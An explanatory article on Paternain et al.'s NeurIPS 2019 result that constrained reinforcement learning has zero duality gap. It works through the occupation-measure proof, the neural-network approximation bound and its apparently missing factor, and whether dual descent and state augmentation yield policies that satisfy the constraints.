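# Paternain et al.'s zero duality gap result for constrained reinforcement learning

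## What problem does the paper address, and what was known before it?

In constrained reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to maximize one reward while keeping other quantities, such as energy use or time in a dangerous place, within limits. Engineers often enforce the limits with penalties: breaking a limit reduces the agent's reward, and training adjusts the penalty until the agent complies. This method works on a substitute for the original problem, called the dual problem. The best value of the dual problem can differ from that of the original, and the difference is called the duality gap. Paternain, Chamon and two colleagues, all at the University of Pennsylvania, proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (NeurIPS 2019) that the gap is zero for a broad class of these problems.

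### The constrained problem

Suppose a robot must cross a grid to reach a goal. The short route goes over a bridge that its operators consider unsafe, and a longer route avoids it. Paternain and colleagues use a similar grid in their experiment. At each step the robot is in some state, here a square of the grid, and takes an action, here a move. Its policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each state.

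Two reward functions score every step. The first, r_0, pays 10 at the goal and −1 anywhere else, so that it favors speed. The second, r_1, is −1 on the unsafe bridge and 0 elsewhere. The value of a policy under reward r_i is the expected discounted sum

V_i(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t r_i(s_t, a_t) ],

where s_t and a_t are the state and action at time t and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The quantity −V_1 is then the expected discounted time on the bridge. An operator who tolerates half a step of it sets a threshold c_1 = −0.5 and requires V_1(π) ≥ c_1. With m such requirements the problem is

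P* = max over π of V_0(π), subject to V_i(π) ≥ c_i for i = 1, …, m.

This is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The limits apply to averages over many runs, so a policy that satisfies them may still sometimes cross the bridge.

The older and simpler practice is to choose a weight w_i for each requirement by hand and maximize V_0(π) + Σ w_i (V_i(π) − c_i). Because expectation is linear, this is ordinary reinforcement learning with the single reward r_0 + Σ w_i r_i, and any standard algorithm applies. However, the operator knows how much time on the bridge is tolerable but not what penalty per step will produce it.

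Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) showed in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* that a fixed penalty weight that works on one task can fail on another. They trained six simulated robots to move while keeping average motor torque below 25%. A weight of 0.1 brought four of them under the limit but left the swimmer at 32.8% and the humanoid at 28.5%. A weight of 100 cut the swimmer's torque to 2.4% but left the humanoid at 30.5%. A robot could also meet the limit and earn almost no reward. At a weight of 0.1, the "half-cheetah" robot used 13.9% torque and earned a reward of −0.4. With a weight that adapted during training, it earned 1,547 at 26.7% torque, slightly over the limit.

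### The dual problem

The constrained formulation leaves the price to the optimization. Each constraint gets a Lagrange multiplier, a non-negative weight λ_i that prices the shortfall on it, and the Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = V_0(π) + Σ λ_i (V_i(π) − c_i).

This is the hand-weighted objective with λ in place of w. The dual function d(λ) is the largest Lagrangian value that any policy can reach at those multipliers, and the dual problem is to choose the multipliers that make it as small as possible:

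D* = min over λ ≥ 0 of d(λ), where d(λ) = max over π of L(π, λ).

Two short arguments explain the appeal. First, if π* solves the constrained problem, every margin V_i(π*) − c_i is at least zero, so for any λ ≥ 0

d(λ) ≥ L(π*, λ) ≥ V_0(π*) = P*,

and therefore D* ≥ P*. Second, for each fixed policy the Lagrangian is a linear function of λ plus a constant, and a maximum of such functions is always convex. The dual problem thus has no false minima in which a descent method could get stuck. It also has only one variable per constraint: a single number for the robot, however large the grid, whereas a policy on a continuous space has infinitely many degrees of freedom. The hard part is evaluating d(λ), which means solving an ordinary reinforcement learning problem each time.

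The upper bound D* could still lie far above the true optimum P*. The difference D* − P* is the duality gap, and strong duality holds when it is zero. If the gap were large, even optimal multipliers would correspond to a reward that no policy satisfying the constraints can earn. For convex problems, a standard sufficient condition for strong duality is Slater's condition, which here means that some policy π meets every constraint strictly, with V_i(π) > c_i for all i. The robot's problem satisfies it because the detour gives V_1 = 0, above the threshold of −0.5. Under a total ban on the bridge, c_1 = 0 and the condition fails, since V_1 can never exceed zero.

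However, CMDPs are not convex in the policy. Suppose the goal is two moves to the right, one policy always moves right, and another never does. Averaging their action probabilities gives a policy that moves right half the time in each square. This policy reaches the goal in two moves with probability 1/4, but the average of the two original policies' success rates is 1/2. Probabilities multiply along a path, so the value is a nonlinear function of the policy, and the textbook theorem does not apply.

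The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives a two-state example that can be solved exactly. In the left state, the agent can stay, for a reward of 0 under both r_0 and r_1, or move right, for +1 under r_0 and −1 under r_1. In the right state, it can only stay, for +1 under both. Only the first step counts (γ = 0), and the constraint is V_1 ≥ 0. The agent starts in the left state with probability 2/3, and from there it stays with probability p. Then V_0 = 1 − 2p/3 and V_1 = (2p − 1)/3. The constraint requires p ≥ 1/2, so the best choice is p = 1/2, which gives P* = 2/3.

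The Lagrangian is linear in p, so it always has a maximum at p = 0 or p = 1. The dual function is therefore d(λ) = max(1 − λ/3, 1/3 + λ/3). Its minimum, at λ = 1, is also 2/3, so the duality gap is zero.

If we allow only deterministic policies, p must be 0 or 1. Always moving right (p = 0) violates the constraint, so p = 1 and P* = 1/3. The dual function is unchanged, so D* is still 2/3 and the duality gap is 1/3. Whether a gap exists therefore depends on which policies are allowed. The example also shows the limits of a fixed weight, which the post points out for CMDPs in general. At λ = 1, every value of p gives the same Lagrangian, so even the optimal multiplier does not identify the policy that solves the constrained problem.

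### Training methods before 2019

Reinforcement learning researchers had used primal-dual methods for well over a decade without establishing the size of the duality gap. These methods alternate between improving the policy on the weighted reward and automatically adjusting the multipliers. They raise a multiplier when the agent violates the corresponding constraint and lower it when the agent satisfies that constraint with slack.

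Borkar (2005), in *An actor-critic algorithm for constrained markov decision processes*, proposed and analyzed an early actor-critic algorithm for constrained problems, in which an actor chooses actions and a critic estimates how good they are. His analysis relies on updating the Lagrange multipliers much more slowly than the policy, so that they barely change while the policy adapts to them. Bhatnagar and Lakshmanan (2012), in *An Online Actor–Critic Algorithm with Function Approximation for Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, developed a version for long-run average costs that approximates the values with a function instead of storing them exactly in a table. They proved that it converges with probability one to a locally optimal solution, and tested it on routing in a queueing network with limits on average queue length.

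Tessler and colleagues applied the approach to neural networks. In their algorithm, the critic learns fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier slowest of all. On the six robots, it held torque between 24% and 27% in five cases and at 15.2% in the sixth, without hand-tuning the weight. They proved that the algorithm converges to a fixed point, but this point is guaranteed to satisfy the constraint only under an added assumption. In the basic version, the assumption is that every local minimum of the constraint cost satisfies the constraint. They noted that convexity might guarantee convergence to the true optimum, but that constraints in practice are not convex.

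*Convergent Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (October 2019) makes the same diagnosis. It states that existing theory guaranteed only a stationary point, where the gradient with respect to the policy parameters vanishes, and that Lagrangian updates could be unstable. Its method instead solves a sequence of simplified constrained problems.

These algorithms could fall short in two ways. Training could stop at a poor local optimum for the current multipliers, or it could succeed completely but the dual problem's optimal value could differ from the original problem's. Paternain and colleagues addressed the second problem. They argued that because the policy changes faster than the multipliers, the algorithms behave as if they were solving the dual problem, yet "there is no guarantee on how small the suboptimality is."

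### The three claims, and who proved the first

Paternain et al. make three claims. First, if all rewards are bounded and Slater's condition holds, the dual optimum D* equals the primal optimum P*. Second, if the policy comes from an ε-universal parametrization, meaning a family such as a large neural network that can come within ε of any policy in every state, the dual optimum of the parametrized problem differs from P* by at most an amount proportional to ε. Third, dual descent, which approximately maximizes the Lagrangian and then takes a gradient step on the multipliers, brings the dual value close to P* in a bounded number of steps.

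The paper takes its title from the first claim, whose novelty is open to dispute. In the NeurIPS reviews of *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019), the second reviewer reported finding no other work on constrained reinforcement learning that mentioned the duality gap. The first reviewer was more worried about Slater's condition, and still considered it a strong assumption after the authors' reply, because a designer can pick thresholds that no policy can meet. That reviewer accepted that finding a zero gap under the condition was non-trivial.

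Researchers in operations research and control theory studied constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs) long before reinforcement learning researchers did. Their key idea was to describe a policy by its occupation measure, the discounted share of time it spends on each state-action pair. Values are linear in this measure, and the CMDP becomes a linear program, a problem with a linear objective and constraints. Borkar's *Convex Analytic Methods in Markov Decision Processes* traces the linear programming approach back to Manne's work on problems with finitely many states and actions.

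Borkar (1988), in *A Convex Analytic Approach to Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the discounted occupation measures form a compact convex set when the set of states is countable and the set of actions is compact. He also sketched applications to constrained problems and showed that an optimal policy exists, but he did not formulate a Lagrangian dual. Paternain and colleagues cite Borkar's theorem at the decisive step of their proof, although their state space is a compact region of Euclidean space, which is generally uncountable.

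Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, reduces the finite-state problem to a linear program, derives the dual program by a Lagrangian argument, and then extends the theory to infinite state and action spaces. Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, shows that, for countable state spaces and under suitable conditions, there is no gap between the two linear programs. Discounted cost is a special case. The dual linear program has more variables than the dual problem defined above, because it also includes multipliers for the equations that tie occupation measures to the dynamics. Its value is at least D*, and D* is at least P*, so if the linear programs have no gap, the Lagrangian dual has none either.

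The 2019 paper was not the first to prove a zero duality gap for continuous spaces either. Hernández-Lerma and González-Hernández (2000), in *Constrained Markov control processes in Borel spaces*, treated discounted problems on Borel spaces, a very general class that includes the compact regions in the 2019 paper, and allowed unbounded costs. They proved that there is no duality gap between an equivalent linear program and its dual, and that under further assumptions the dual also has a solution. Paternain and colleagues do not cite this article, and they cite Altman's book only as a general reference on CMDPs.

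Later authors differ on whom they credit for the result. Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024), in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, credit both Altman and Paternain and colleagues, and note that the result follows from a standard minimax theorem stated in Altman's book. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, credit only Altman and call the result widely known.

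Credit for the equality D* = P* belongs more to the older literature. The reviewer's failure to find that work shows how little of it had reached reinforcement learning. Paternain and colleagues gave a compact proof in terms that people training agents use. They have a stronger case for originality in their other two claims, which connect the equality to neural-network policies and to the algorithms already in use.

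## Why is the gap zero, and what changes when the policy is a neural network?

The duality gap is zero because the constrained problem is convex in the occupation measure, even though it is not convex in the policy. A new two-state example is enough to work through the whole argument numerically.

An agent starts in state A. At each step it stays there with probability q or moves to state B, which it can never leave. The objective reward r_0 is 1 in A and 0 in B, and the constraint reward r_1 is 0 in A and 1 in B. The discount factor γ is 0.9. The agent is still in A at time t with probability q^t, so

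V_0 = 1 + 0.9q + (0.9q)² + … = 1/(1 − 0.9q).

Every step earns 1 under exactly one of the two rewards, and the discount weights add up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10, so V_1 = 10 − V_0. Always staying in A would maximize V_0, but the constraint V_1 ≥ 4 requires the discount weights of the steps spent in B to total at least 4.

### Averaging occupation measures instead of policies

Always staying (q = 1) gives V_0 = 10, and leaving at once (q = 0) gives V_0 = 1. Averaging the two policies gives q = 0.5 and V_0 = 1.82, far below 5.5, the average of the two values.

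The proof by Paternain and colleagues averages the occupation measures instead. In symbols, the discounted share of time that a policy spends on each state-action pair is

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a).

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. If the rewards are bounded, the infinite sum and the expectation can trade places, and the value becomes

V_i = 1/(1 − γ) · Σ r_i(s, a) ρ(s, a),

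where the sum runs over all state-action pairs and turns into an integral on continuous spaces. This expression is linear in ρ.

In the example, ρ has three entries: staying in A, leaving A, and being in B. It is (1, 0, 0) for q = 1 and (0, 0.1, 0.9) for q = 0. The average of the two is (0.5, 0.05, 0.45), which gives A a share of 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55. Since V_0 is linear in ρ, its value at the average is 10 × 0.55 = 5.5, as we wanted. Staying accounts for 0.5 of the 0.55 spent in A, so a policy that produces this average should stay with probability q = 0.5/0.55 = 0.909. The value of that policy is 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.909) = 5.5.

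Suppose the agent tosses a coin once before the start, then stays in A forever on heads and leaves at once on tails. The runs that stay account for almost all the time spent in A. The value of q has to be so high because an agent that randomizes at every step must stay about ten times out of eleven to match the same shares.

The same construction works in general. With finitely many states and actions, a non-negative ρ is the occupation measure of some policy exactly when, for every state s′,

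Σ_a ρ(s′, a) = (1 − γ) p_0(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} ρ(s, a) p(s′ | s, a).

Here p_0 is the distribution of the first state and p(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to s′. The equation balances the time spent in a state against the flow into it. Chen and colleagues list these conditions and recover the policy π(a | s), as above, by dividing ρ(s, a) by its sum over all actions in state s. In states the agent never visits, the policy can be chosen arbitrarily. Since the equations are linear, any weighted average of two solutions is also a solution, so the set of occupation measures is convex. For continuous spaces, the proof relies on Borkar's theorem.

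The rest of the proof depends on this convexity. Chen and colleagues show that it fails for teams of agents that randomize independently. Uncertainty about the dynamics can also create a duality gap, according to Ma and colleagues.

### From convexity to a zero gap

The perturbation function P(ξ) is the best objective value possible when each threshold c_i is changed to c_i + ξ_i, so P(0) = P*. The next step is to show that P is concave, meaning that the optimum for an average of two sets of thresholds is at least the average of the two optima.

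The best policy for each set of thresholds has an occupation measure, and some policy produces the average of these measures. Because values are linear in the measure, that policy meets the averaged thresholds and achieves the average of the best policies' objective values. The best policy for the averaged thresholds does at least as well.

In the example, V_1 ≥ 4 + ξ means V_0 ≤ 6 − ξ, so P(ξ) = 6 − ξ for ξ between −4 and 5. Below −4, the constraint no longer binds and P stays at 10. Above 5, no policy satisfies the constraint, and P is −∞ by convention.

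At this point Paternain and colleagues cite a standard result, which they call Fenchel–Moreau: if P is concave and Slater's condition holds, strong duality follows. The reason is geometric. Slater's condition leaves room to raise every threshold slightly, so P is finite on all sides of ξ = 0. A concave function has a line through such a point that lies on or above its graph everywhere (a plane, if there are several constraints). Write the slopes of that line as −λ*_i. Raising a threshold never improves the optimum, so each λ*_i is non-negative, and

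P(ξ) ≤ P* − Σ λ*_i ξ_i for every ξ.

Now take any policy π and let ξ_i be its margin, V_i(π) − c_i. The policy meets the thresholds shifted by exactly this much, so V_0(π) ≤ P(ξ). Combining the two inequalities gives

V_0(π) + Σ λ*_i (V_i(π) − c_i) ≤ P*.

The left side is the Lagrangian at λ*. It is at most P* for every policy, so d(λ*) ≤ P* and therefore D* ≤ P*. Since D* is also at least P*, the two are equal, as Theorem 1 states.

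In the example, the Lagrangian is V_0 + λ(V_1 − 4) = (1 − λ)V_0 + 6λ, where V_0 can range from 1 to 10. Its maximum over V_0 is 10 − 4λ for λ ≤ 1 and 1 + 5λ for λ > 1. This maximum is smallest at λ = 1, which gives D* = 6. The constrained optimum is also 6, at q = 0.926, so the example confirms that the gap is zero. The multiplier λ = 1 means that each extra discounted step the operator requires in B lowers the objective by one unit.

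The first NeurIPS reviewer of Paternain et al.'s paper suspected that the theorem was circular. The reviewer wrote that, under the usual definition, the gap is zero whenever Slater's condition holds, "which is precisely what the theorem claims to prove." But Slater's condition guarantees a zero gap only for convex problems. If the agent can choose only q = 0 or q = 1, Slater's condition still holds, because leaving at once gives V_1 = 9, which is above 4. But leaving at once is now the only policy that meets the constraint, so P* falls to 1. As in the earlier example with deterministic policies, the dual function does not change, so D* is still 6 and the gap is 5.

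The gap of 5 comes from the shape of the perturbation function P. With deterministic policies, P drops from 10 to 1 just after ξ = −4 and stays there until ξ = 5. Under Slater's condition, which this example satisfies, the dual optimum is the value at ξ = 0 of the lowest concave function on or above P. Between ξ = −4 and ξ = 5, that function is the straight line from (−4, 10) to (5, 1), so the dual optimum is 6, while P(0) is only 1. Allowing randomized policies raises P to that line, which closes the gap.

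Allowing randomized policies also makes the problem easier to solve. Finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard even with one constraint, as *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* notes, whereas the randomized version is a linear program.

Chen and colleagues give a shorter proof. Written in terms of ρ, the Lagrangian is linear in ρ for fixed λ and affine in λ for fixed ρ. Both variables range over convex sets, so a standard minimax theorem lets us swap the maximum over ρ and the minimum over λ without changing the value. Maximizing over ρ first gives D*, and minimizing over λ first gives P*, because the minimum is −∞ for a policy that violates a constraint and V_0 for a policy that meets them all.

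With finitely many states and actions, this argument needs only a policy that meets the constraints, not Slater's condition. Slater's condition is still useful because it bounds the multipliers. If a policy π̃ meets every constraint with margin at least δ, then P* = d(λ*) ≥ V_0(π̃) + δ Σ λ*_i, so the multipliers add up to at most (P* − V_0(π̃))/δ. In the example, leaving at once has margin 5 and value 1, so the bound is (6 − 1)/5 = 1, which equals the optimal multiplier. When the thresholds leave only a small margin, the multipliers can be very large, which weakens the paper's guarantee for neural networks.

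### Policies with a limited number of parameters

Theorem 1 lets the agent use any policy whatsoever. A neural network can represent only the policies that its parameters θ allow. Definition 1 of Paternain and colleagues measures the shortfall. A family of policies π_θ is an ε-universal parametrization if, for every policy π, some θ satisfies

max over s of ∫ |π(a | s) − π_θ(a | s)| da ≤ ε.

The integral, or a sum for discrete actions, adds up the differences in action probability. It ranges from 0 for identical policies to 2 for policies that never choose the same action. If the agent in the example can choose q only up to 0.99, the worst case is q = 1. The nearest allowed policy then differs by 0.01 in the probability of staying and by 0.01 in the probability of leaving, so ε = 0.02.

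A small error at each step might grow over a long run, since a slightly wrong action leads to slightly wrong states. Lemma 1 bounds the accumulation:

∫ |ρ(s, a) − ρ_θ(s, a)| ds da ≤ ε/(1 − γ).

At any time t, the two policies' distributions over state-action pairs differ for two reasons. The policies choose differently in the same state, which adds at most ε, and they may already be in different states, which adds at most the whole difference from time t − 1. Let Δ be the discounted average of this difference over time. Then Δ ≤ ε + γΔ, so Δ ≤ ε/(1 − γ). In the example, the occupation measures for q = 1 and q = 0.99 differ by 0.183, which is close to the lemma's bound of 0.2.

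Theorem 2 turns the lemma into a statement about the dual problem. As printed, it reads

P* ≥ D*_θ ≥ P* − (B_r0 + ‖λ*_ε‖₁ B_r) · ε/(1 − γ).

D*_θ is the dual optimum when the Lagrangian is maximized over parametrized policies only. B_r0 bounds |r_0|, and B_r bounds the absolute value of every constraint reward. The vector λ*_ε contains the optimal multipliers for the unrestricted problem with every threshold raised by B_r ε/(1 − γ), and ‖λ*_ε‖₁ is their sum. If no policy can meet the raised thresholds, this sum is infinite and the lower bound is vacuous.

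The upper bound holds because a maximum over fewer policies cannot be larger, so D*_θ ≤ D* = P*. The lower bound comes from comparing, for each fixed λ, the best unrestricted policy for the Lagrangian with its nearest parametrized neighbor. Lemma 1 limits the difference between their occupation measures. Because the rewards are bounded, this also limits how much the Lagrangian falls, though the limit grows with λ. The growing part is a fixed amount per unit of multiplier, and subtracting it from the Lagrangian is equivalent to raising the constraint thresholds, which produces the harder problem. Evaluating that problem's Lagrangian at λ*_ε and the original optimal policy π* gives the stated bound.

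The theorem compares the parametrized dual with the unrestricted optimum P*, not with P*_θ, the best value a parametrized policy can achieve within the constraints. Paternain and colleagues write that with a parametrization the duality gap "is no longer null." *Learning General Parameterized Policies for Infinite Horizon Average Reward Constrained MDPs* (2024) makes the same point for long-run average rewards, where strong duality holds over all policies but in general fails within a parametrized class.

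Suppose the policy can set q only to multiples of 0.02. Every q is within 0.01 of an allowed value, so again ε = 0.02. Since q = 0 and q = 1 are both allowed, the dual function does not change and D*_θ = 6 = P*. The loss that Theorem 2 bounds is therefore zero. But the optimal q of 0.926 is not allowed, and 0.94 violates the constraint. The best remaining choice is q = 0.92, which gives P*_θ = 5.81 and a parametrized gap of 0.19.

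### A missing factor in the bound

The constant in Theorem 2 appears to be wrong. Paternain and colleagues define the occupation measure so that (1 − γ)V_i = ∫ r_i ρ. Converting a difference in occupation measures into a difference in values therefore requires division by 1 − γ. Their proof leaves this division out when it compares the two Lagrangians. Restoring it gives

D*_θ ≥ P* − (B_r0 + ‖λ*_ε‖₁ B_r) · ε/(1 − γ)²,

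and the raised thresholds that define λ*_ε must rise by B_r ε/(1 − γ)² as well.

The two-state example can test both versions of the bound. Under the constraint V_1 ≥ 4, limiting q to 0.99 does not change the optimal value, because the optimal q is already lower. The test therefore uses V_1 ≥ −5, which every policy satisfies strictly. The multipliers are then zero and P* = 10, at q = 1. With q limited to 0.99, the best value is 1/(1 − 0.891) = 9.17, and D*_θ is the same. This value violates the printed lower bound of 10 − 0.02/0.1 = 9.8 but satisfies the corrected one of 10 − 0.02/0.01 = 8.

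The corrected constant comes from redoing this step of the proof, not from a published erratum. Later papers repeat the original scaling. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) includes the factor 1/(1 − γ) in its linear program formulation, then drops it at the same point in the proof. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) also includes the factor in the value, then states a loss of order ε/(1 − γ).

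The qualitative conclusion still holds, because the loss shrinks to zero with ε as long as Slater's condition keeps the multipliers bounded. The printed scaling is correct if values are expressed as per-step averages (multiplied by 1 − γ). The corrected constant also gives a bound on the parametrized gap that Theorem 2 does not state. If we solve the problem with the raised thresholds and replace the solution with its nearest parametrized neighbor, the extra margin absorbs the approximation error, so the neighbor meets the original constraints. P*_θ therefore obeys the same lower bound as D*_θ, and the parametrized gap is at most the loss term.

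But the correction matters for realistic discount factors. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.02, with rewards between 0 and 1, the printed theorem raises each threshold by 2. The corrected theorem raises it by 200, but no policy's value can exceed 100. If the original thresholds are non-negative, no policy can meet the raised ones, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Limiting the loss to 1, out of a maximum value of 100, would require ε = 0.0001 even if the multipliers were zero.

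### Can a network come close enough?

The first NeurIPS reviewer objected to the title of the paper's section on neural networks, "There is (almost) no price to pay by parametrizing the policies." The reviewer did not notice the missing division, but called the title an exaggeration because γ is usually close to 1, so even ε/(1 − γ) can be large. The reviewer added that training rarely reaches the accuracy that approximation theorems guarantee, even when the network is expressive enough. After the authors replied, the reviewer accepted that Definition 1 is weaker than the uniform approximation common in that literature, but objected that the approximation must still hold in the worst state.

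That requirement is severe. Suppose a vehicle should always brake beyond a certain line and never before it. A network whose action probabilities vary continuously with position cannot reproduce the jump. It must use nearly the same probabilities just before and just after the line, so its error on one side is at least 1, however large the network is. But the proof of Lemma 1 uses only the average error over the states that the original policy visits. A network that is wrong only in a narrow strip around the line, which the vehicle crosses quickly, could have a small average error and a correspondingly small loss. The definition could be relaxed to bound this average instead, which would answer much of the reviewer's objection about the worst state.

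Paternain and colleagues also concede that most policy networks in the literature are not universal approximators of distributions, because for continuous actions they usually output only a mean and sometimes a variance. This is a problem for constrained tasks, whose solutions often have to mix distinct actions, as q = 0.926 does. If the best policy steers sharply left half the time and sharply right the other half, a single bell curve can cover only one of the two, which leaves an error of about 1, half the maximum.

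Networks that assign a probability to each action in a short list avoid this problem, but they still have to share parameters across states. Paternain et al. tested a simple form of such sharing in a grid experiment. They grouped squares of the grid and made the policy behave identically within each group, so larger groups meant a larger ε. The duality gap grew with the size of the groups, and when the groups were very large, the agent could not learn a successful policy.

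## Does a zero gap mean that training finds a safe policy?

A zero duality gap means that the dual problem has the same optimal value as the original constrained problem, but the final policy may still violate the constraints, even if the multipliers are exactly right. "Safe training" can mean that the policies produced during training satisfy the constraints on average, that the policy deployed at the end satisfies them, or that the agent satisfies them while it is still learning. Standard theory for dual methods covers only the first.

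### The dual descent algorithm

Paternain and colleagues solve the dual problem with an algorithm they call dual descent. It starts with every multiplier at zero and repeats two steps:

1. Run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on the weighted reward r_0 + Σ λ_i r_i. The result is a policy that approximately maximizes the Lagrangian.
2. Measure the policy's value V_i under each constraint reward, and replace λ_i with max(0, λ_i − η(V_i − c_i)), where η is a step size.

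The second step is gradient descent on the dual function. By Danskin's theorem, the slope of d(λ) with respect to λ_i is the margin V_i − c_i of a policy that maximizes the Lagrangian, so measuring the margins gives the gradient.

The convergence result, Theorem 3, assumes that the first step always succeeds approximately: for every λ, the learned policy's Lagrangian is within δ of the best that the parametrization allows. It also assumes Slater's condition for the parametrized problem. Then for any accuracy α > 0, the algorithm reaches multipliers λ_K with

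P* − (loss from Theorem 2) ≤ d_θ(λ_K) ≤ P* + ηB/2 + δ + α

after at most ‖λ_0 − λ*_θ‖²/(2ηα) rounds. Here d_θ is the dual function for parametrized policies, λ*_θ is its minimizer, and B bounds the sum of the squared margins. A smaller step size gives a tighter bound but requires more rounds.

The guarantee depends heavily on the assumption about δ. The Lagrangian is not concave in the network's parameters, so the theory does not rule out the learner stopping at a poor local optimum. The Lagrangian also grows with the multipliers, so it is demanding to require a single δ that holds for all of them. In practice, most primal-dual methods do not run the first step to completion, because solving a full learning problem in every round would take too much computation.

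Even with δ = 0, Theorem 3 bounds only the dual value d_θ(λ_K), not the constraint values of the policy. An unsafe policy can have a Lagrangian equal to P* if its extra reward exactly offsets the penalty for violating the constraint. In the two-state example, always staying in A earns 10 and misses the constraint by 4, so at λ = 1 its Lagrangian is 6, which is P*. Theorem 3 therefore does not prove that the policy converges to an optimal one, although the paper's introduction states that primal-dual algorithms "in fact converge to the optimal solution under mild assumptions."

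Paternain and colleagues tested dual descent on the grid with two bridges, where the agent had to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. The policy was a table of probabilities for four moves in each square. When they solved the first step exactly with Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm, the duality gap effectively vanished. The gap shrank more slowly when they replaced Dijkstra's algorithm with a single policy-gradient step, which nudges the action probabilities toward a higher weighted reward. With both methods, the agent eventually crossed by the safe bridge.

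The 99% requirement makes this an easy test of the final policy. A shortest-path solver returns a fixed route that either always or never uses the unsafe bridge. If the constraint applies directly to the probability of avoiding the bridge, the unsafe route misses the requirement by 0.99 and the detour exceeds it by 0.01. The multiplier therefore rises 99 times as far after an unsafe round as it falls after a safe one. Once the multiplier is near its optimum, about 99 rounds in 100 produce the detour, so training will almost certainly stop on a safe policy. With a 50% requirement, about half the rounds would produce the unsafe route.

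### When the right multipliers do not determine the policy

All four researchers who wrote the 2019 paper later published a counterexample to the idea that dual methods find the optimal policy, in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana et al., 2021). In the example, an agent must monitor two regions, R1 and R2. It must spend at least a third of its time in each, and otherwise as much time as possible in a third place, R0. From R0 it can move to either region, but from a region it can only stay or return to R0. Values here are long-run averages per step instead of discounted sums, so V_0, V_1 and V_2 are the shares of time spent in R0, R1 and R2.

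The optimal policy chooses between the two available actions with probability 1/2 everywhere. This gives each place a third of the time, so P* = 1/3. The Lagrangian is

V_0 + λ_1(V_1 − 1/3) + λ_2(V_2 − 1/3).

At λ_1 = λ_2 = 1, the Lagrangian equals V_0 + V_1 + V_2 − 2/3. The three shares always add up to 1, so the Lagrangian is 1/3 for every policy. These multipliers are optimal and the duality gap is zero, but maximizing the Lagrangian at these multipliers does not favor the optimal policy over one that stays in R1 forever.

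No other weights work either. If both are below 1, the agent does best by spending half its time in R0, the most the layout allows. That leaves only half for the two regions, which need two thirds between them. If one weight is 1 and the other is lower, the agent has no reason to visit the region with the lower weight. If either weight is above 1, the agent settles permanently in the region with the larger weight. If the weights are equal and above 1, the agent could toss a coin to decide where to settle, which would satisfy both constraints on average over many runs. But in each run, it would neglect one region and spend no lasting time in R0.

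Such ties are common. An ordinary reinforcement learning problem, including the weighted problem at the optimal multipliers, always has a deterministic optimal policy, but the optimal policies of a constrained problem are often all random. Since every optimal policy of the constrained problem also maximizes the Lagrangian at the optimal multipliers, the random policy and the deterministic one must tie. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that fixing the multipliers, even at their optimal values, turns a constrained problem into an ordinary one. If only one policy maximizes the Lagrangian at the optimal multipliers, that policy solves the constrained problem.

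### Safety on average

Dual descent does satisfy the constraints on average over training, and the multiplier update shows why. Each round raises λ_i by at least η times the shortfall c_i − V_i. Starting from zero, K rounds therefore give

(1/K) Σ_k (c_i − V_i(π_k)) ≤ λ_i / (ηK),

where λ_i is the multiplier after the last round. Slater's condition keeps the multipliers bounded if the first step of each round succeeds, so the average shortfall shrinks toward zero or below. The individual policies may still alternate between violating a constraint and satisfying it with room to spare.

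One way to use this average is to store all the policies and pick one at random for each run. In *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out that storing every policy takes a lot of memory, and that the constraints hold only on average over the random choice, so the policy a particular robot receives may violate them badly. Averaging the action probabilities or the network weights does not help, because values are not linear in either. In a small problem with known dynamics, we could average the occupation measures and recover a single policy from the result. For neural networks, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues call finding a compact description of the average policy "a difficult problem in itself."

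Their remedy, state augmentation, keeps updating the multipliers after training. During training, the policy receives the multipliers as an extra input and learns to maximize the weighted reward for many values of them. During deployment, the agent starts with all multipliers at zero, then repeatedly acts for a fixed number of steps and updates each multiplier based on the reward it just collected. The multipliers record how far behind the agent is on each requirement. If the agent stays away from R1 for too long, λ_1 rises until the agent goes there.

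In the monitoring problem, the resulting policy switched between always leaving R1 and always staying there. Neither behavior is optimal, but the share of time in R1 averaged exactly 1/3. Ordinary primal-dual training switched the same way, but with a delay, because the policy had to relearn its behavior each time. In a run of 400,000 rounds, λ_1 rose above 1 at about round 382,000, but the policy didn't respond until about round 390,000.

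Calvo-Fullana and colleagues then tested state augmentation on a continuous square with four regions, which the agent had to monitor for at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time. They trained the policy for a million iterations and deployed it in 100 independent runs of 200,000 steps. Every run met all four requirements. But the task had no objective besides the requirements (r_0 was zero), so the experiment did not measure how much reward the method gives up to meet them.

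Their theorem guarantees that each run satisfies the constraints in the long run with probability one, and that the expected reward is within ηB²/2 of optimal, where B now bounds the size of each step's margin. The constraint guarantee is stronger than one about the average over many runs. The theorem requires the agent to measure its constraint rewards during deployment, and the policy to perform well across the range of multipliers it may encounter. It also allows long temporary shortfalls, which may be acceptable for a patrol that can make up lost time, but not when a single violation does lasting damage. Discounting makes it harder to catch up, since later steps count for less.

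*Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) extends the method to teams of agents. Its experiments used a fixed step size, so the multipliers stayed near their optimal values without converging to them.

### Guarantees for the final policy

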